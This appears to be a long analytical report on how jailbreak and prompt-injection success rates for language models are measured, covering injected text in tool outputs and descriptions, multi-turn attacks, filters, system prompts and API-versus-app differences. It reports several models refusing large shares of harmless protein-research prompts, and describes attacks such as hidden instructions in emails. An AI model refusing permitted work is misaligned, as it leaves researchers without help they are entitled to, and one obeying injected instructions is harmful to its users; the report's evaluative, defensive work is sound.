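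The 13 models in the study form 78 pairs. In 35 of them (44.9%), the model that was safer in one position was less safe in the other. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so knowing the ranking in one position helped little in predicting the other. Some of these reversals involve models with similar attack success rates and may be due to chance, but others are far too large to be explained by chance. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Flash rose from 8.8% with the text in the tool output to 74.6% with it in the description, while the rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 54.9% to 6.8%.

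The averages for the two positions were 37.5% and 31.5%. They were close because large effects in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, so a report that gave only the averages would understate how much position matters. Because only the position of the text changed, this design supports a stronger conclusion than Cisco's comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks. However, Sakib and colleagues used one main attack text, and a different one might produce another pattern.

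### Choosing what to test and repair next

When failures cluster in a slice, a developer has good reason to test that slice again and, if the weakness persists, to fix it. The second test should use new prompts, because the worst of many slices often ranks worst partly by chance, and its failure rate will tend to fall on a retest even if the model hasn't changed.

Developers should look for clusters of successful attacks in their own model's results. The high-risk procedures and content types in Cisco's study come from the pooled results of 15 models, and the Nova models contributed most of the successes, so a team working on Claude could easily get a different list. Sakib and colleagues provide some evidence for checking each model separately. They used a model's results in three areas of work, such as banking and travel, to predict which position of the hostile text would be more dangerous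 in a fourth, and were right 76.9% of the time. When they chose the position using results from other model families instead, they found fewer successful attacks than they would have by always testing tool outputs.

A few direct tests can be enough to choose which position to test further. Sakib and colleagues tried five pairs of attacks on each model in each area, with the text in both positions, and then tested only the position where more attacks had succeeded. This found about 73% of the extra successful attacks they would have found if they had always known the more vulnerable position.

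How urgently a slice needs fixing depends on how often attacks succeed in the test, how much harm a success would do, and how often people are likely to attempt such an attack. Profanity is near the top of Cisco's list, but few people would fix it before a slice with a lower success rate that covers suicide or weapons.

Breaking down each procedure's results by subject also helps a developer see whether the procedure works on every subject or only on some. Conley and Chang suggest broad changes to how the model follows instructions if it works on every subject, and training on the particular subjects if it works only on some.

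After a repair, the developer needs to test the other slices again. On a set of banking tasks, Sakib and colleagues tried a defense that repeats the user's request to the agent. It cut the success rate of attacks placed in tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks in tool descriptions was 54.6%, slightly above the 51.1% without the defense. A filter that withheld tools from the agent stopped every attack in both positions, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

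### No universal score

Combining these slices into a single safety score requires choosing their weights in advance, and no set of weights suits everyone. A school and a bank, for example, face different attackers and would be harmed by different failures.

Adding more tests to the score doesn't remove the problem. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four safety tests for agents and found no evidence that the four rankings agreed. Agreement was 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how reliably a combined score from four benchmarks would rank models if the benchmarks or the software around the models changed. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so such a score could be anything from completely unreliable to quite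 reliable.

Customers can instead take the published rate for each slice and apply their own weights, provided that the slices measure what they care about, which the labels alone don't ensure. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared how their five benchmarks ranked models within each category of harm. For fraud, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.84, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. The correlation was 0.39 for the category that includes hate speech and only 0.29 for privacy. A bank can probably rely on another organization's fraud results when it chooses a model, but for privacy it should read the prompts first or write its own.

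## Why a difference between models does not show its cause

A customer who replaces Amazon's Nova Micro with Claude Opus 4.5 can expect far fewer of the attacks in Cisco's set to succeed. The comparison is much less useful to a developer who wants the same improvement, because it doesn't show which part of Claude to copy. The two models may differ in size, training data, safety training, release date, reasoning and their providers' filters, and any of these could have produced the gap.

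Statisticians call this problem confounding. A drug trial avoids it by assigning patients to treatments at random, so the groups differ in other ways only by chance. Nobody assigned safety training or filters to Cisco's models at random, so Conley and Chang are right to describe their design as only comparative. Statistical adjustment can't help much either. To separate the effect of filters from that of safety training, for example, an analyst would need models with similar safety training but different filters, and developers of closed models rarely disclose enough to identify such models.

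### The developer's priorities

In its blog post about the study, Cisco nevertheless suggests that companies' priorities help explain the gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates. It writes that models with a wide gap tended to come from companies whose public statements stress capability, while narrow gaps were more common among companies that stress safety. This explanation is plausible because a company that cares more about safety may train its models more to resist long, manipulative conversations.

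The 15 models come from only five companies. Suppose someone labels two of the companies "safety" and three "capability", and the two safety companies turn out to have the narrowest gaps. There are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so labels assigned at random would give this result one time in ten. Even the clearest possible pattern would therefore not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Counting the 15 models separately doesn't solve the problem, because models from one company probably share much of their data and training methods.

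The blog post also draws on Cisco's 2025 study of eight open-weight models, each from a different developer. Chang and colleagues reported these rates:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.5 |
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.8 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.6 |
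| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.9 |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.9 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.3 |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.5 |

Chang and colleagues also read the developers' technical reports and found that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security in theirs. Alibaba and Mistral have the two widest gaps, and DeepSeek has the fourth widest. If the reports were unrelated to the gaps, these three would rank that high only about 4% of the time. However, the researchers seem to have looked for an explanation after seeing the gaps, and they could have picked another feature of the developers, so the evidence is weaker than 4% suggests. Meta, which has the third widest gap, did describe precautions against malicious use.

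Google's results are the hardest to explain by a developer's priorities. Chang and colleagues suggested that Gemma's narrow gap might come from Google's emphasis on alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developer intends. But in the 2026 study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the widest gap, at 55 points. Google's priorities may have changed, but a simpler possibility is that Gemma 3 1B is too small to follow a long attack to its end. It has about one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 70 billion for the Llama model. Priorities also don't easily explain why Grok 4.1 Fast's gap is 54 points with reasoning off and 19 with it on, since xAI's priorities are the same in both cases.

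In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that developers differ in some way that matters. They compared at least three models from each of seven developers. After they adjusted for general knowledge, the developer still had an effect size of 0.57 on resistance to jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1. But this effect covers everything a developer does, including its data, its training methods and any filters on its servers. Wang and colleagues warn that none of their findings are causal, and the result can't show that developers' priorities are the reason.

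### Open weights

Another common explanation is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are less safe than closed ones. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a test that Scale AI ran in September 2026. Six models answered 1,849 single-turn prompts that people had written to get help with hacking. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model marked a response as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

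The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best were under 1%. With this many prompts, a difference of at least 28 points is too large to be due to chance. Oathout and colleagues conclude that open-weight models answer much of what frontier models refuse, but they give a figure for only one open-weight model. They don't name any of the six models, and Scale AI sells red teaming to AI developers.

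Cisco's two studies give a less consistent picture, with open models looking much worse than closed ones in conversations and somewhat better on single prompts. Multi-turn attacks succeeded on average 64% of the time against the eight open models and about 28% of the time against the 15 closed ones. Single-turn attacks succeeded on average 13% of the time against the open models and about a fifth of the time against the closed ones. Neither comparison is fair, because Cisco used different single-turn prompts in the two studies and may have changed the multi-turn attacker too.

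Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them. The model would give the same responses the day after publication as the day before, so openness can't by itself explain a result like Scale AI's. Something else that tends to go with openness must be responsible, and there are several candidates:

- A closed model's provider may run filters that the tester can't see, whereas a downloaded model comes without them.
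- Companies that sell access to a closed model may spend more on safety training, since they have to answer for what it does.
- Companies that publish weights may leave safety to whoever builds the product. Chang and colleagues quote Meta as putting developers "in the driver seat" on this.
- The open and closed models in a test may differ in size, age or general capability.
- Scale AI does red teaming for frontier developers, so their models may already have trained on similar prompts.

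Filters alone could produce a gap as large as Scale AI's. Suppose every model would give a harmful answer to 40% of the prompts, and the closed models' filters block three quarters of those answers. The closed models would score 10% and the open ones 40%, even though the models themselves were equally safe.

Openness does create a risk because, as Chang and colleagues point out, anyone with the weights can train the model further and remove its safety behavior. An attack success rate for the original model doesn't measure how easy that would be.

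### General capability

More capable models may be harder to fool. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety scores mostly reflect general capability. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated this score with the models' results on many safety benchmarks. Results on about half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability or with the computing power used in training. A developer could use such a benchmark to present a more capable model as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

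In the jailbreak tests, by contrast, the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to break. The correlation between capability and resistance was −0.31 for human-written jailbreaks, and −0.43 and −0.28 for two automated attacks. None of the three tests shows safety rising with capability, although Conley and Chang introduce their study by citing Ren and colleagues for the claim that meta-analyses link single-turn attack success rates to capability. All three tests used requests from HarmBench, one of the benchmarks that Conley and Chang criticize.

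The models in that study are now old. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with models from 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with two knowledge tests and safety with 50 forbidden requests in three jailbreak templates. The correlation was +0.08 among 21 models and +0.34 (interval 0.03 to 0.60) when they added newer models, for a total of 41. Even the higher correlation would mean that capability accounts for only about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in the models' ranks.

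Their study also shows how easily a pattern among a few models can mislead. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between two safety measures, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A striking correlation in a table of 15 models may be misleading too.

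A weak correlation between capability and attack success doesn't prove that capability has no effect. A more capable model may be better at recognizing a disguised request but also better at following the complicated instructions in some attacks, and the two effects could cancel out. In Cisco's study, multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano. Size alone is no better a predictor. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models with one multi-turn attack, which succeeded on every goal against both Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 3 (675 billion).

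### One model with one setting changed

Cisco's study comes closest to an experiment in its test of Grok 4.1 Fast, whose multi-turn rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47% with reasoning on. The testers chose the reasoning setting themselves, while the developer and release stayed the same. The drop of about 45 points is too large to plausibly be due to chance, since the half-width for the multi-turn difference would be about 9 points even with a correlation of 0.5 between attacks in the same conversation.

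This supports a causal claim much better than a comparison between two companies' models does. The claim is that switching the setting lowered these attacks' success rate on this service, and it still depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that both settings use the same underlying model. Cisco describes them that way, and xAI wrote that both modes of the predecessor, Grok 4 Fast, use the same weights, "steered via system prompts". If Grok 4.1 Fast works similarly, the switch may change the system prompt as well as the reasoning, and the prompt could account for part of the drop. The switch could also send requests to a different service. Microsoft, for instance, lists *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* separately in its model catalog.

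A difference in results can be attributed to the models only if everything else on the server, including any filters and the limit on response length, stayed the same between the two tests. The judge must also have read the same part of each response. If it read only the final answers, it would have missed harmful text in the reasoning.

Young reports a similar contrast, but attributing it to reasoning requires a stronger assumption. The multi-turn attack succeeded on 97% of goals against Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and on 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking. Young treats this as a controlled test of reasoning because the two have the same architecture and number of parameters. But Young also lists them as separate models, and models with the same architecture can be trained very differently. The drop could come from differences in training instead of the reasoning.

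The evidence is against any simple answer to whether reasoning makes models safer in general. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of four open-weight models with their thinking (reasoning) mode off and on. The company used 224 hostile prompts in Korean, 78% of them conversations that build towards a harmful goal, and the same judge throughout.

| Model | ASR, thinking off | ASR, thinking on | Change in points |
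|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% | +21.8 |
| A.X K1 | 59.4% | 65.2% | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.9% | 21.0% | −0.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1% | 40.6% | −25.5 |

With 224 prompts, the changes for A.X K1 and Qwen3.5 could be chance, but those for A.X K2 and GLM-5.1 are too large to be. Thinking made GLM-5.1 safer and A.X K2 less safe on these prompts, so someone who tested only one of them would have reached a conclusion about thinking that depended on which model they chose. Thinking also moved Qwen3.5 into first place, ahead of A.X K2.

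SK Telecom suggests that the effect depends on how a model's safety behavior is divided between its reasoning and its final answer. In the main stage of A.X K2's fine-tuning, safety examples made up about 2% of the examples without reasoning but only 0.5% of those with it, so the model may have learned to refuse mainly when it answers directly. This explanation is only a guess, because later training used both modes about equally and SK Telecom did not retrain the model with different proportions to test it.

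The main Grok 4.1 model is closely related to Grok 4.1 Fast but shows a different pattern. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 7% of harmful single-turn requests with thinking and 5% without. When the user added a jailbreak, the rates were 2% and 0%. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, they were 14% and 4%. Cisco used a different model and different tests, so these figures don't contradict its Grok 4.1 Fast result, but they are a good reason not to extend that result to other models or attacks.

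### Designs that can show a cause

An outside tester could strengthen the Grok comparison without the developer's help by sending each prompt both with and without reasoning, in random order and over the same period. If the tester ran all the trials without reasoning one week and the rest the next, an unannounced change to the service could look like an effect of reasoning. Random order spreads the effects of such changes over both settings.

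Models are easier to experiment on than patients in one respect. A patient can't both take a drug and not take it, but a tester can open a fresh conversation and try the same prompt under the other setting. If Y_i(1) is the judge's mark for prompt i with the setting on, and Y_i(0) is the mark with it off, the estimated average effect on N prompts is

$$\hat{\tau}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\big]$$

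A negative value means the setting makes attacks less successful. If turning reasoning on or off also changes the system prompt, the provider could separate the two effects by testing all four combinations of reasoning (on or off) and system prompt (old or new).

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) comes close to this design with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have a built-in switch for thinking. Each model responded to about 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection, both with thinking off and with thinking on.

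| Qwen3 model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | +6.0 |
| 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | +3.3 |
| 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | +10.6 |

Qwen3's weights are public, so a tester can keep the model and all the software around it fixed. Random order therefore matters less than it does for a closed service. The result is good evidence that thinking made these three models answer more of these requests.

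That experiment doesn't show what thinking does to Qwen3 in general. *SafeRBench* (2025) used the same switch and found that thinking increased risk in the smallest Qwen3 model and the largest (235 billion parameters), but made the mid-sized ones safer. The two papers used different tests and different definitions of harm, since *SafeRBench* considered risk levels and how easily someone could act on a response, as well as refusals. A well-designed experiment can therefore establish a cause for one set of prompts and one way of judging responses without showing that the effect holds for others.

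A tester can study a single safeguard in the same way, by running the attack set with and without it. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that jailbreaks almost always succeeded more often in thinking mode. It also tested a safeguard that inserts safety instructions into the model's reasoning, which significantly reduced the chance of harmful content. Comparing thinking mode with and without the instructions isolates their effect more directly than comparing a protected model with another company's unprotected one.

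When the two tests happen on different dates, the tester also needs a model that hasn't changed for comparison. Suppose the attack success rate falls from 30% to 18% after a company adds a filter. Over the same period, the rate for an unchanged model without the filter falls from 25% to 21%, because the judge has become less likely to label a response harmful. The filter's effect is then closer to 8 points than 12, assuming the judge's change affected both models equally.

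To find out whether one part of training makes a model resistant to attack, researchers have to train versions that differ only in that part. *Objective Matters* (2026) did this with the training objective, the formula that determines what a model learns from each example. It used different objectives to fine-tune five small open models on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics, and measured the attack success rate after 25,000, 100,000 and 400,000 tokens (pieces of text) of training. The choice of objective hardly mattered early in training, but with more training it became the main influence on the balance between safety and performance. On a legal-reasoning task, the models were most resistant when trained with ORPO, an objective that teaches a model to prefer good answers over rejected ones.

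Each version starts from the same model and gets the same amount of training, so developer priorities, release dates and hidden filters can't explain these differences. But training is partly random, and repeating each run with a new random seed would show how much of a difference is due to chance. The five models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the effect could be different in a large commercial model. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model with one component changed, so only its developer can run the experiment on it.

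## How system prompts, filters and settings change the result

Few people use a model in the form that researchers test. The customers of a bank's assistant reach the model through everything that the bank and the developer have put around it, which together make up the deployment configuration. Conley and Chang state that their study "does not characterize deployed-product behavior with system prompts, content filters, or custom orchestration". (Orchestration is the software that coordinates a model's calls and tools.)

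In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang argues that guardrails reduce risk without eliminating it, and that the base model "sets the floor" for any product. If the floor means the lowest level of safety, this is true of a filter that only blocks text, since blocking can't make a failed attack succeed. But a system prompt that tells the model never to disappoint a customer, or a web page with hidden instructions, can lower safety below that floor by letting in attacks that would have failed against the base model alone.

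### One request through a product

Suppose a fraudster asks the bank's assistant to write a message that tricks another customer out of a password. An input filter may check the request before it reaches the model. If the filter blocks the request, the attempt fails and the attack success rate (ASR) falls. But some services pass a flagged request to another model, as Anthropic does with hacking requests. The result then depends on how well that model resists the attack.

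The system prompt can raise or lower the rate. An instruction to discuss only the bank's services can make the model more likely to refuse the fraudster, while an instruction to answer every question fully can make it more likely to comply. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared how often 19 models refuse prompts about protein design. They gave every model the same short system prompt and rejected a version that claimed expertise in biosafety, because that wording might have made the models more willing to help with dangerous requests.

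The model's settings can also change the attack success rate. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was much lower with reasoning turned on. A higher temperature makes rare responses more likely. A low limit on response length may cut off a harmful answer before it becomes useful, which lowers the rate if the judge looks for usable detail.

Tools and retrieved documents give an attacker another way to reach the model. Instructions hidden in an email bypass a filter that checks only what the user types. Tools can also make a successful attack more harmful, because an assistant that can transfer money can take actions that a plain chatbot can only describe. The ASR counts a harmful action and a harmful description equally, as one successful attack each.

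An output filter then checks the response. It can catch attacks that the input filter missed, since a disguised request may still produce plainly harmful text. But if the product displays text as the model generates it, the user may read the harmful part before the filter removes it. The tester then has to decide whether to count that as a successful attack.

Account monitoring works over a longer period. It doesn't change the chance that a single try succeeds, but it limits how many tries an attacker gets. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the provider suspends the account after a share s of failed tries, an attacker who never gives up succeeds before losing the account with probability

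$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)s}$$

With p = 1% and s = 5%, this is about 17%. Without monitoring, the same attacker would eventually succeed. With five accounts instead of one, the chance rises to about 60%, so the value of monitoring depends on how easily people can open new accounts. A test that sends each prompt once can't measure these effects.

### Why the layers' rates do not simply multiply

For a single try, let I mean that the prompt passes the input filter, H that the model then gives a harmful response, and O that this response passes the output filter. The model's system prompt, settings and tools all affect H. The product's rate is

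$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{product}} = P(I)\cdot P(H\mid I)\cdot P(O\mid I,H)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The second factor is therefore the model's failure rate on the prompts that got past the input filter, and the third is the output filter's miss rate on the harmful responses that this model gave to those prompts.

A buyer usually has separate figures for the filter and the model. The filter's maker may report that it blocks 90% of attacks, and a published comparison may report that 10% of attacks succeed against the bare model. Multiplying the 10% that pass the filter by the 10% that succeed gives a combined success rate of 1%, but this is correct only if the filter is equally likely to block attacks that would have succeeded and attacks that would have failed.

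Suppose both figures come from the same 1,000 attacks. The filter lets 100 through, and 100 succeed against the bare model. If they are the same 100, the product's rate is still 10% and the filter has achieved nothing, because it stopped only attacks that the model would have refused anyway. If the two groups don't overlap at all, the product's rate is 0%. In general, if a share a of attacks passes the filter and a share b succeeds against the bare model, the product's rate lies between

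$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(a,\,b)$$

The attacks that succeed against the model and those that get past the filter may overlap more than chance would produce, because a disguise that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from the filter, especially if the filter is itself a language model. But the overlap would be smaller if the filter's developer trained it on jailbreaks known to work. Measuring the overlap requires running the filter and the model on the same attacks.

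The overlap can also differ between models, so adding the same filter to two models can reverse their order:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successes against the bare model | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Share of those successes that the filter catches | 50% | 90% |
| Successes against the product | 50 (5%) | 20 (2%) |

Without the filter, model A fails half as often as model B, but with it, A's product fails more than twice as often as B's. This could happen if most of the attacks that work on B are blunt requests, which a filter detects easily, while only well-disguised requests work on A.

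Averaging the filter's performance over both models would hide the reversal. The filter caught 230 of the 300 successful attacks, or about 77%. Applying 77% to each model would predict rates of about 2.3% for A and 4.7% for B, which puts them in the wrong order. If the filter caught the same share of each model's failures, the order could never change. It would have to catch more than 80% of A's failures for A's product to keep the lower rate.

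### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A recent public comparison includes some of these layers for some models and leaves them out for others. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the Safety Index, which a benchmarking firm launched on December 1, 2026. The index covers 56 models and combines five evaluations. Four (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA) draw on public tests. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the firm's own and tests whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

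The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. In the risk taxonomy that the firm developed alongside it with NVIDIA and Microsoft, the areas not deferred include offensive hacking, self-harm and child safety. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This should reduce arguments about whether a refusal was correct, but it makes the score of little use for judging a model's behavior in the omitted areas.

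For each harm type, each model receives both harmful and harmless requests. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. A higher score is better, unlike with an ASR.

Quite different models can tie on any score that combines the two rates. If refusals counted twice as much as helpful answers, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 80% of harmless ones would score 90. A model that refused 85% of harmful requests and answered every harmless one would also score 90, although it would let through three times as many harmful requests.

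Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own endpoints, with whatever filters the makers run there. It runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers (programs that label text as harmful or safe). The firm says it wants to simulate how a motivated attacker could use each model. The unequal treatment makes sense for that purpose, because an attacker can download an open model and run it without a filter but can't switch off a filter on a developer's server.

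The index is a poor guide to which developer trained its model better, because a filter may account for part of a closed model's score. It also doesn't show which model would be safest in a company's own product. A company that hosts an open model can add a filter, and the model might then do as well as a closed one that ranked far above it. A closed model bought through a cloud provider may come with different filters from those on the developer's own endpoint.

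### Refusals by the service and refusals by the model

A model can refuse a request itself, perhaps with an explanation or a safer suggestion, or the service's filter can stop the request or the response and show the user an error or a standard notice. Both count as failed attacks, but the difference matters to a buyer who may move the model to another host. Refusals that come from the model's training should mostly survive the move, though a new system prompt may weaken them, while those that come from the filter may disappear. The provider can also loosen or tighten its filter without changing the model.

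For *RefusalBench*, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse and sent each to every model five times. Four Claude models refused all 75 tries each. The service returned all 300 of those refusals as filtered content, so we can't tell what the models would have written. No harmful response reached the user, but P(H | I), the model's own failure rate in the equation, is unknown. It could also be close to zero, or the filter could be blocking many harmful responses.

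In the main part of their study, Weidener and colleagues used 141 prompts in groups of three. Each group kept the same task and changed only the biological target, from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous organism or a toxin. After adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk, they found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's API as for the other models. The interval was wide, from 5.7 to 77.6, when they allowed for similarity among responses from the same model. The judges attributed 99.8% of the Claude refusals to safety policy, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a few fixed refusal templates. They attribute the higher odds of refusal to the access path as a whole, meaning whatever mixture of training, system prompts and filters Anthropic provides.

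That interpretation seems right, although the uniform reasons are weaker evidence for a filter than the filtered responses are. A model trained to cite its developer's policy whenever it refuses would also get the same label nearly every time. Direct evidence would require running the same prompts with the filter off, which usually only the provider can do.

Outside testers can sometimes use a model with its safety filters off. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that one developer gave its outside evaluators an API with the normal user-facing filters and another with the safety filters disabled. Running the same attacks through both would measure how much the filters contribute. Other researchers have less access. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) tested four models through Microsoft's Azure cloud with its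 content filter at the minimum setting, which is not necessarily the same as no filter. It attributes the results to the models and warns that finished assistants may behave differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* publishes HELM Safety responses from models run without a system prompt, but any filters on the developer's side would still apply.

### What safeguards cost in refused harmless requests

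Weidener and colleagues also tested the effect of the system prompt by running 36 of their prompts on five models under four alternative system prompts. For the three models that weren't from Anthropic (Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro), each model's refusal rate varied by 27 to 87 percentage points depending on the system prompt. A published rate for one of these models could therefore be far from its rate in a product with different instructions. The order of the providers stayed the same under all four system prompts.

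The two Claude models' overall refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points across the four system prompts. All of that variation was on the harmless prompts, of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 42% and 62%. It refused every prompt at the two higher levels of risk under all four system prompts. For this model, a better-chosen system prompt would have helped legitimate researchers without weakening protection on the higher-risk prompts tested.

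A provider can also add refusals without gaining any measurable protection. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the refusal rate on prompts about ordinary human proteins rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while the rate at the highest level of risk stayed at 100%. In paired tries, the newer version refused 112 times where the older one had not, and the reverse happened once. On this test, the change only made things harder for researchers with harmless requests. However, the test could not show an improvement at the highest level, because the older version already refused everything there, and the stricter version may resist disguised requests better.

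A model can be highly protective without refusing many harmless requests. Grok 4.20 refused all 75 tries with the clearly harmful prompts and only 3% of those about ordinary human proteins. On the highest-risk research prompts, it refused 81.7% of the time, less often than the Claude models. Whether models should refuse these prompts is debatable, because the prompts describe legitimate research on dangerous targets.

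The figures so far concern refusals of direct requests, not attacks. Safeguards against attacks can have drawbacks too, as did the filter Sakib and colleagues tried on agents, which withheld tools. Claude Opus 5 did better on claude.ai than through the API, which suggests that safety instructions help, but the site may also differ from the API in other ways.

Even a filter with a small false alarm rate can block many legitimate messages in a product, because nearly all messages are harmless. Suppose a bank's assistant gets 100,000 messages a day and ten of them are attacks. A filter that catches nine of the ten but also blocks 1% of harmless messages will wrongly block about 1,000 messages a day. A test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless prompts can estimate the 1% rate, but the bank has to multiply that rate by its own harmless traffic to estimate how many messages the filter will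 wrongly block.

### The API, the app and the host

A developer often offers the same model through an API and through its own chat app, which adds a system prompt and perhaps filters, memory and web search. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared how the two moderate responses to sensitive statements and found systematic differences. According to a summary by the anti-censorship project Lantern, which covers a test of 100 statements with GPT-4o as the judge, the web apps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 moderated 18% of responses, compared with 9% through Gemini's API and 13% through OpenAI's.

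If each statement counts once and the analyst ignores the pairing, the margin of error for the difference on Gemini is about 9 points, as large as the difference itself. The other judges also rated the apps as stricter, but their estimates of the difference varied, so its size is less certain than its direction. A small classifier flagged 82% of app responses and 58% of API responses. For Gemini, the ratio of app to API moderation was 7 to 1 with Claude as the judge and 2 to 1 with GPT-4o. For ChatGPT, it was almost 16 to 1 with Claude and 1.4 to 1 with GPT-4o.

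Testing a model through its API doesn't establish whether it will behave better or worse in its app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app, which referred users to help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found more sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the apps overall than through the APIs, though its design could not isolate which feature of the apps was responsible.

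The same app can behave differently by text and by voice. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) counted protective behaviors in 30 responses from each of four models in each setting, and found that the voice products gave more of one kind of protection than the raw API but less of another. Safety confirmation never appeared through the API, but it appeared in up to 28 of a model's 30 responses in the text app and in 4 to 22 by voice. Medical directives appeared in every response through the API and in the text app, but by voice the count fell to 25 for Claude and Gemini, 21 for GPT and 10 for Grok.

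The most careful comparison of APIs and apps used ordinary benchmarks, not attacks. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the app. They turned off memory and, where they could, tools, and opened a new chat for every prompt. They sent the two copies of each prompt within seconds of each other, so a model update was unlikely to explain a difference, and repeated everything five times.

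Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average in the apps than through the API, and responses to repeated prompts were less consistent. The seven systems' API and app rankings had an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 92.8% and GPT-5.3 Instant 91.5% through the API. In the apps, GPT-5.3 Instant scored higher, with 93.9% compared with 90.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

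Wang and colleagues tried to make the APIs of five systems behave like their apps by adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts. The responses became about as inconsistent as the apps', but the average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature made no significant difference to accuracy on the two benchmarks they tried, and changing the amount of reasoning had a modest effect in only one case. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the providers may have served different versions of the models in the apps. Still, outside testers can't assume that an API set up to resemble an app will behave like the app.

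The difference between API and web results can also change over time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how strongly models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning scored about the same through the API (74.8) and on the web (71.7). In another of the study's snapshots, its API score was a steady 75, but its web average was 5.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the web (35.7) than through the API (15.0) in that snapshot, so no fixed correction would convert an API result into a web result.

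Differences in wording also matter for judging. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that an API and a chat app could select the same answer to a safety question but explain it differently. API responses sometimes contained only the answer, while app responses almost always added more text. A judge that reacts to length or tone may therefore score the two responses differently even though the selected answer is the same.

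Results for an open-weight model may also depend on which company hosts it. Hosts may compress the weights to save money, cap the length of responses or introduce bugs. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted endpoints for six open models with copies the firm ran itself, and 24 scored significantly lower. The index measures tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long texts, so it doesn't show whether those endpoints were also easier to attack. Compression might weaken a model's refusals, or it might make the model worse at following a complicated jailbreak. Buyers therefore can't assume that a model will behave the same way on two hosts.

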